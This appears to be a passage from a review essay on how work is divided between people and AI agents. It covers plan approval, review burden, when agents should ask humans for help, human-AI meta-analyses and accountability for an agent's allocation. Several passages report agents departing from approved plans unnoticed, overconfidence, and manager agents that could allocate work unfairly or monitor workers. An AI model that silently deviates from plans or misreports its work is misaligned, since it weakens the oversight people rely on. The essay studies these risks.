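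More recent workplace evidence mainly concerns requests to approve single actions. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner said they often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry, and another said they almost stopped reviewing when a deadline was near. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, approval requests didn't explain what the action would do.

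Approving one plan might be less tiring than answering hundreds of separate requests, but a person can still accept a long plan without reading it. A company that measured only how often its agent consulted people wouldn't notice this. In Trumpler and colleagues' 240 simulations, a simple program played the user and approved everything, and each approval still counted as a consultation.

### When the plan changes after approval

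When Magentic-UI's orchestrator determines that it needs a new plan, it returns to the planning stage and asks the user to approve the new version. This step prevents the orchestrator from openly replacing the plan without permission, but it may still depart from the plan without detecting the change.

In the separate study, the 12 participants used Magentic-UI for an hour to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices, with all three tasks running at once. Four said it followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it didn't adopt their changes. Three also found it excessive to have to approve a new plan when they had just asked for the change.

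He and colleagues didn't let participants change the plan after the work began, so a participant who noticed only then that one of the currency transactions was missing couldn't add a step for it.

People may also rely too much on an approved plan after the work is finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some software developers judged an agent's work by reading its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Reading the plan is much quicker than reading the code, but users in Mittal and colleagues' study often complained that agents had departed from a plan, so it may be a poor record of what the agent did.

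*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes that the agent review its work at two stages. Before following a plan, it looks for ambiguities and asks the user about any unresolved choice that would have important consequences. Before reporting its results, it reviews any important adjustments it made, for example because a tool failed. This should help it report changes more honestly. But the agent is reviewing its own work, and the second review can only reveal some mistakes, not prevent them, such as when the payments agent has already sent a final demand to the wrong customer.

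Permissions could make the person's assignments harder to bypass, although this is an inference that none of these studies tested. If the clerk keeps "contact customers" as their own step, software could block the agent's access to the email account. Even if the agent then rewrote the plan, it could not email customers from that account. A step such as "decide whether the supplier is right" would be harder to protect this way, because the agent needs no particular tool to make a decision.

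### The time and effort of review

In the study by He and colleagues, participants who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. The researchers expected the study to take 30 minutes, but paid participants who could control both the plan and the actions for an extra 10 minutes.

Developers report similar burdens at work. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had decreased. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The paper recommends that managers count supervision as work and leave enough time for it. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* felt that following an agent too closely would make them more its maintainer than its user.

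Repeated changes to the plan add to the time a person spends reviewing it. Suppose the payments agent writes a plan of 30 subtasks and the clerk spends 20 seconds reading and assigning each one. This takes ten minutes, which is short compared with the hours the job would otherwise take. If the agent revises the plan six times and the clerk rereads everything, the total is 70 minutes. The agent may also have to wait each time until the clerk is free. Highlighting the changes would reduce the reading, and three people in the Magentic-UI study asked for changes to be more visible.

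Cocoa's users could choose how to balance waiting against checking. Some ran one step at a time because they didn't want the agent to waste effort building on an earlier mistake. Others let it continue while they looked over its first results, knowing they could rerun the later steps. The second approach suits a search for papers better than a batch of payments, which the company might not be able to reverse.

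### Editing boundaries that the agent drew

Someone who edits a plan starts from the agent's division of the work. Participants in the Cocoa laboratory study edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. They may have left the other steps unchanged because the steps were good, because changing them was too much trouble, or because they didn't think of another way to divide the work.

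A step in the agent's plan can also cover too much for a person to keep just the part they want. On three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had only two steps. Five of the 12 participants in their user study complained that plans were wordy and combined several ideas in one step.

Letting people reassign steps also isn't enough. If the agent divided the 100 invoices by supplier, the clerk could decide who got each batch, but to reduce the expected errors, the clerk would have to replace the ten batches with one for routine invoices and one for disputed ones. The editor that He and colleagues used had a button for splitting a step but none for combining steps. In such an editor, the clerk would have to rewrite some steps and delete the rest to regroup the invoices.

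*Learning to Delegate and Act with DELEGACT* (Verstappen, Cardinaels and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory assembly system that is meant to find better boundaries before a person sees the plan. The system starts with a video of a skilled worker assembling a product and explaining each action. GPT-5 breaks the video into small steps and assigns each one to the worker or to a cobot, a robot designed to work alongside people. It bases each choice on the worker's skills, the robot's limits and details of the parts, such as their weight, and gives a reason for it. The worker can override an assignment, lock the ones they want to keep and have the system redo the others.

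The model is instructed to further split any step that either the person or the robot could plausibly do. For example, tightening a bolt becomes two steps, in which the person aligns and lightly tightens the bolt and the robot finishes tightening it. The invoices need the same kind of split. But like the Fitts list, the rule doesn't help with a step that both can do equally well, such as passing a small part.

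Verstappen and colleagues tried the system on a virtual reality headset made from laser-cut plates and on an air compressor. For the headset, it suggested that the robot hold one plate steady while the worker lined up the other. For the compressor, it assigned repetitive tightening to the robot and precise alignment to the worker. It also assigned the worker the parts that were too heavy for the robot, which could lift only 2 kg, but it did not account for the time needed to change the robot's tools. These were illustrations, and the researchers did not run a user study or measure performance.

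The factory system also has the advantage of a video in which a person completes the whole job. The worker can check the proposed steps against it and correct where each one begins and ends. The clerk has no recording of a dispute that has never come up before, and has to judge the payments agent's step boundaries from the plan alone.

None of these studies compared people who edited an agent's plan with people who first wrote their own, so it is unclear how strongly the agent's draft influences them. A company could test this by having half of its clerks divide the job on paper before they see the agent's version, then comparing how the two groups divide it. Cocoa offers several plans, which might reduce the influence of any one draft, but only if the plans divide the work differently.

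## Can the agent decide what to hand to a person?

A clerk who edits the payments agent's plan has to read all of it, including the many subtasks that need no help. Letting the agent decide when to involve the clerk would save most of that reading. But the agent would then be allocating work that it had also divided, so the result would depend on how accurately it estimated its own abilities and the clerk's.

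### Calling a person like a tool

An agent calls a search engine or a database when a subtask needs one. In *Human Tool*, it can call its user in much the same way. Crowdsourcing systems had treated people as callable services for years, but people or ordinary software usually fixed the structure of the work. Here the language model breaks the goal into a tree of subtasks, following hierarchical task analysis, and decides at each point whether it or the user should act. It has three kinds of reason to call the user:

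- **Capability:** the subtask needs judgement, creativity or action in the physical world.
- **Information:** the user has expertise, private facts or preferences that the model lacks.
- **Authority:** the user has to permit something or take responsibility for it.

The payments agent might ask the clerk to judge whether a supplier's excuse is plausible (capability), to say which customer phoned last week (information), or to approve waiving a late fee (authority).

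Before the work starts, the user answers eight multiple-choice questions about themselves, and the answers go into the model's prompt as a profile. One example profile describes a traveller, Alice, who can plan simple trips, is often unsure of her preferences, and is happy to delegate everything except major decisions. The prompt also includes instructions to give the user step-by-step guidance and encouragement, with light humour and a moderate number of emoji.

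The capability part is in effect a short Fitts list in a prompt, although the paper doesn't describe it that way. It assigns judgement, creativity and physical action to people, and "analysis, computation, and information processing" to the model. The 1951 list also gave judgement to people and computation to machines. But the model applies its list each time it writes a subtask, so the payments agent could consult the list when it discovered two customers with the same name.

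This helps with tasks that nobody listed, but it doesn't keep the entries up to date. If models become better than most users at creative work, the agent will keep sending creative subtasks to users until somebody edits the prompt. The profile is also a self-assessment, and people can misjudge their own skills.

The parts about information and authority should last longer. A better model still has no access to a phone call that nobody recorded, and skill at arithmetic doesn't give it the authority to forgive a debt.

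### The experiment

*Human Tool* tested its system with 32 people. Half planned trips, such as three days in Santa Maria for four people from Las Vegas on a budget of $3,700, and the other half wrote story outlines. Everyone did two comparable 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary chat assistant, in varied order. Both systems ran on GPT-4o and had the same tools for the task.

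A program checked whether the trips met requirements such as the budget. A language model scored the stories, and 20 people also compared them two at a time.

| Measure | Human Tool | Ordinary chat | p | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip accuracy | 86.7% | 72.7% | 0.003 | 0.9 |
| Story score from a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 | 0.006 | 0.8 |
| Win rate in human comparisons of stories | 61.1% | 37.1% | 0.003 | 0.9 |
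| Mental effort when writing stories | 70.6 | 87.9 | 0.016 | −0.7 |

The effect sizes are the paper's t statistics divided by four, the square root of the 16 participants per task. An effect size of 0.9 means the average difference between a participant's two results was 0.9 times the standard deviation of those differences. These are large effects, but estimates from 16 people are imprecise. Mental effort also fell for the trips, but not significantly (p = 0.08). The researchers used many questionnaires and say they report only significant results, so the full set of ratings was probably less favourable than the published ones.

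In the experiment, people did better with this agent leading the work than with an ordinary chat assistant, even though the model, tools and time were the same. The agent's choices about who should do each subtask may not have caused the improvement, because Human Tool also had the profile, the step-by-step structure and the coaching, and participants credited the clear steps. A stricter test would give the ordinary assistant all three and leave out only the agent's decisions about when to call the user.

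The researchers also didn't run the agent alone, so it is unclear how much the users' answers improved the results. A trip's accuracy depended on requirements that a program could check, and the agent may not have needed some of the answers to meet them.

Asking was also unusually easy, because each participant was already sitting in front of the system with nothing else to do, whereas a payments clerk might be on the phone. In the logs, the agent consulted users mostly at important decisions, such as choosing between options, but the researchers don't report how often it failed to ask when it should have. Some participants said they felt "carried along" by the agent's guidance.

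### When combining people and AI makes results worse

The argument for having the agent lead relies on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. A negative value means the combination of human and AI did worse.

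| Experiments | Combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | Better of person and AI | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | Better of person and AI | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | Better of person and AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
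| AI better than person | Better of person and AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One set of experiments illustrates the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, an AI system 73%, and people using the system 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, an AI system 73%, and people using the system 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system.

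*Human Tool* uses this pattern to argue that people shouldn't lead when the AI is stronger. But in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI had each made a complete decision about the same case. The results therefore suggest that people often overrule a better machine at the wrong moments, and they provide little evidence about who should divide up a job. An agent in charge could make the equivalent mistake by failing to call on a person who was much better than it.

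Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. The average effect across their four results was 0.22 in favour of combining people and AI, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

The original studies also mostly predate language-model agents, and few involved generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) partly fills this gap with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People and AI together again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). They did comparatively well when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks.

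That last finding is encouraging for function allocation, but it is a correlation, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. Generative AI is a broader category than agents, so the update doesn't settle how well people work with a system that writes its own subtasks.

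Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, raise a different objection. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which participants were told whether their answers were right. The typical participant had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

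In studies where the AI explained its answers, the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.30 when participants got feedback, and did worse by 0.31 when they didn't. The positive estimate is uncertain, and no study had varied the feedback experimentally. Still, a clerk who works with the payments agent for months might do better than a participant who saw an AI for an hour, as long as someone tells the clerk how the cases turned out.

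### When should the agent ask?

The prompt in *Human Tool* lists eight conditions under which the model must involve the user, such as a need for private information or authorisation. It doesn't have the model weigh the drawbacks of doing so. A busy clerk would need a more selective prompt.

In a formal model of how language models might assign subtasks to one another, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, define the usefulness of an assignment as its quality minus its cost. Applying the same idea to a choice between the agent and a person gives a simple rule. The agent should ask when

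p_person × V − c > p_agent × V

V is the value of getting the subtask right, c is the cost of asking, and the two p's are the person's and the agent's chances of success.

Suppose V is 100 points, asking subtracts 15, and the clerk succeeds 90% of the time. Asking then yields 90 − 15 = 75 points on average, so the agent should ask whenever its own chance of success is below 75%. If it believes its chance is 85%, it expects 85 points from working alone and doesn't ask. But if its true chance is 60%, it averages 60 points, 15 fewer than if it had asked.

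The agent's estimate doesn't have to be exact. If its true chance of success were 78%, an estimate of 85% would do no harm, because working alone would still be the better choice. Underconfidence can also lower its score. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time but estimates 70% will ask and get 75 points instead of 80.

In this example, a failure is worth zero. If a failure instead does 400 points of damage, the agent that believes it will succeed 85% of the time expects 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25 from working alone and 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 − 15 = 35 from asking, so it now asks. Designers can therefore protect against moderate overconfidence by telling the agent how harmful its mistakes would be. This won't help if the agent is so overconfident that it thinks it is better than the clerk.

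An agent can estimate its average success rate correctly and still ask a person for help at the wrong times. Suppose it succeeds on 99% of one kind of subtask and 61% of another, and meets both equally often, so its average is 80%. If it puts its chance of success at 80% every time, it never asks, because asking earns only 75 points, and it averages 80 points per subtask. If it can tell the two kinds apart, it does the first kind itself and asks about the second, which raises its average to (99 + 75) ÷ 2 = 87 points.

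The rule also needs the person's success rate. If the clerk is new and succeeds only 70% of the time, asking is worth 55 points, so even the agent with a 60% chance of success should work alone. But the agent also needs permission to act, so if only the clerk may forgive a debt, it has to ask however good its judgement is.

### Do agents know their own limits?

As described earlier, language models are often overconfident. The executor in Prasad and colleagues' system judged its success quite accurately, but only after trying the task, and the rule for asking needs a prediction beforehand. Where mistakes are easy to find and reverse, the agent could avoid this problem by trying first and asking for help if a check fails. It couldn't do this with a final demand to a customer.

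Evidence from everyday use is indirect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, its programming agent, mostly by having Claude classify records of its use. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic thinks this suggests the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

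An agent could also ask more questions because a request is long or vague, even if it can't estimate its chance of success. The data would be more informative if they included how often the agent succeeded on the subtasks it chose not to ask about.

The agent's reasons for stopping are easier to interpret. The right-hand column below is an inference, because Anthropic didn't use the categories from Human Tool.

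| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Closest reason in Human Tool |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Information about preferences, or judgement |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Information |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | Authority |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Authority |

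These common reasons for asking don't clearly involve the agent expecting the person to do a step better, so they have little to do with the comparison in the Fitts list. Perhaps people would have done few of the programming steps better, or perhaps the agent didn't recognise those steps. When people interrupted the agent, their most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The agent probably should have asked before some of those interruptions.

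People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to rely less on being asked and more on noticing problems themselves. A mistake in software, where users can run tests, is easier to notice than a payment to the wrong supplier.

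Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. So people usually shape the plan, even where the agent writes most of the detailed steps.

The same data suggest that it matters whom the agent asks. Sessions with users who appeared to be novices at the task met the strictest test of success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. These figures measure the success of whole sessions, not the quality of users' answers to the agent's questions. They come from comparisons between similar tasks, but Claude judged both expertise and success, so its mistakes in the two could be related.

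A company could test its own agent more directly by having it write down its chance of success before each subtask, then asking the clerk to check 50 of those it completed without help. If the agent had predicted 85% and only 30 of the 50 were right, its real success rate would be around 60%, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. The company would need to repeat this for different kinds of subtask, since an average can hide the ones the agent does badly.

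### Models that assign work to others

Amayuelas and colleagues tested the allocation decision by having language models assign work to several workers. In the simplest test, they gave models a table of each worker's cost for each task and asked for the cheapest way to give every worker one task. A standard algorithm solves this exactly. Larger models generally came closer to its answers, but cost more to run. A company that already knows the costs would do better to use ordinary software.

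They then used a simulated kitchen, where agents collect ingredients, cook and deliver dishes before the orders expire. In one arrangement, Claude 3.7 chose every action for every agent. In another, it wrote a general plan whenever an order arrived, finished or expired, and weaker models chose their own actions. With six agents, the results were:

| Arrangement | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
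|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B agents working independently | 40 | $26.00 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 choosing every action | 98 | $27.10 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 planning for Llama 70B agents | 77 | $15.90 | 4.8 |

Planning got the most work done for the money, while full control completed the most orders. The test more relevant to function allocation varied what the planner knew about its workers. The planner assigned work poorly when it had to infer their abilities by watching them, especially if those abilities differed widely. It did better when the researchers told it how often each worker's actions succeeded.

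Those success rates came from the same kitchen, and a company would seldom have comparable figures for its clerks. The planners were also models from early 2025, and newer ones may learn about their workers faster. But an agent gets fewer chances to learn about a person than about a program, because nobody wants to fail to resolve ten disputes so that the agent can estimate their ability.

In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 as a "manager agent" in 20 simulated projects, including a marketing campaign and a contract negotiation. Its staff included AI agents and simulated people, and each project began with a set of tasks and the links between them. One version of the manager worked step by step and could split tasks, reassign them or send messages. Another read the initial tasks and descriptions of everyone's skills, then assigned every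 task at once. A third chose its type of action at random.

| Manager | Goals achieved (0 to 1) | Constraints respected (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned everything at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Worked step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Acted at random | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The version that assigned everything at the start was closest to the classical procedure. It achieved the most goals and finished sooner in 16 of the 20 projects. The step-by-step manager was slow partly because dependent tasks had to wait for the ones given to people. It completed 80% of the tasks in its plans but achieved less than a third of the goals, so finishing tasks was a poor sign of success. However, it was better at respecting constraints, most clearly in projects with a lot of documentation and auditing.

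The test shows that an agent's freedom to keep changing the allocation can make the results worse, but it doesn't establish that static allocation is better. A more capable manager might revise its plans more usefully, and in Koh and colleagues' tests, revising the plan produced most of the benefit. The simulated people also couldn't get bored, refuse a task or point out that the manager had misunderstood it.

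### Who answers for the agent's allocation?

When a person allocates the work, others can ask that person to justify the choice. When an agent allocates it, several people may have influenced the choice without making it. In the two-customers example, the designers wrote the rule for when to ask, a manager set the value of the clerk's time, and the agent estimated its own chance of success. If the agent chooses the wrong customer without asking, the clerk who looks after the accounts may get the blame for a decision they never saw.

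Masters and colleagues use an existing term for this danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame when a complex system fails. They want manager agents to record their actions and reasons so that responsibility can be assigned according to the control each participant actually had. The payments agent would have to record each time it decided not to ask and the estimates behind that decision. The record would then show that the agent had estimated an 85% chance of success, and the company could hold someone responsible for never testing that estimate.

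*Human Tool* lists eight conditions for calling the user, one of which is that somebody needs to take responsibility. It says that calling people tools doesn't reduce their authority, but a user who chooses between two hotels has decided very little about an itinerary the agent designed. If the trip goes wrong because of a flight the agent picked, choosing the hotel is a poor reason to hold the user responsible for the whole plan.

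Baber, Salmon and Waterson argue that nobody can give responsibility to an AI system. We infer from this that the company needs to name someone who answers for the allocation itself, separately from whoever answers for each subtask. That person would need the authority to change when the agent asks a human and to reduce what it may do alone.

The agent's choices also affect what kind of job people have. Ride-hailing and delivery companies already use software to assign jobs and track workers, a practice known as algorithmic management. Masters and colleagues warn that a manager agent could learn from past data to give interesting work to some people or agents and tedious work to others. It might also need to monitor people's messages and performance to do its job. Masters and colleagues suggest building a fairness test into the agent's objective, such as envy-freeness, which means no worker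 would prefer someone else's share of the work.

These are warnings about what could happen, and a simulation can't measure how real workers would respond. A language-model agent could also give people unpredictable work, which a delivery driver rarely faces. The driver knows roughly what the next job will involve because it is always a delivery. A clerk who works for an agent that invents its subtasks may not know what kind of work will come next, and the manager who wrote the clerk's job description may not know either.
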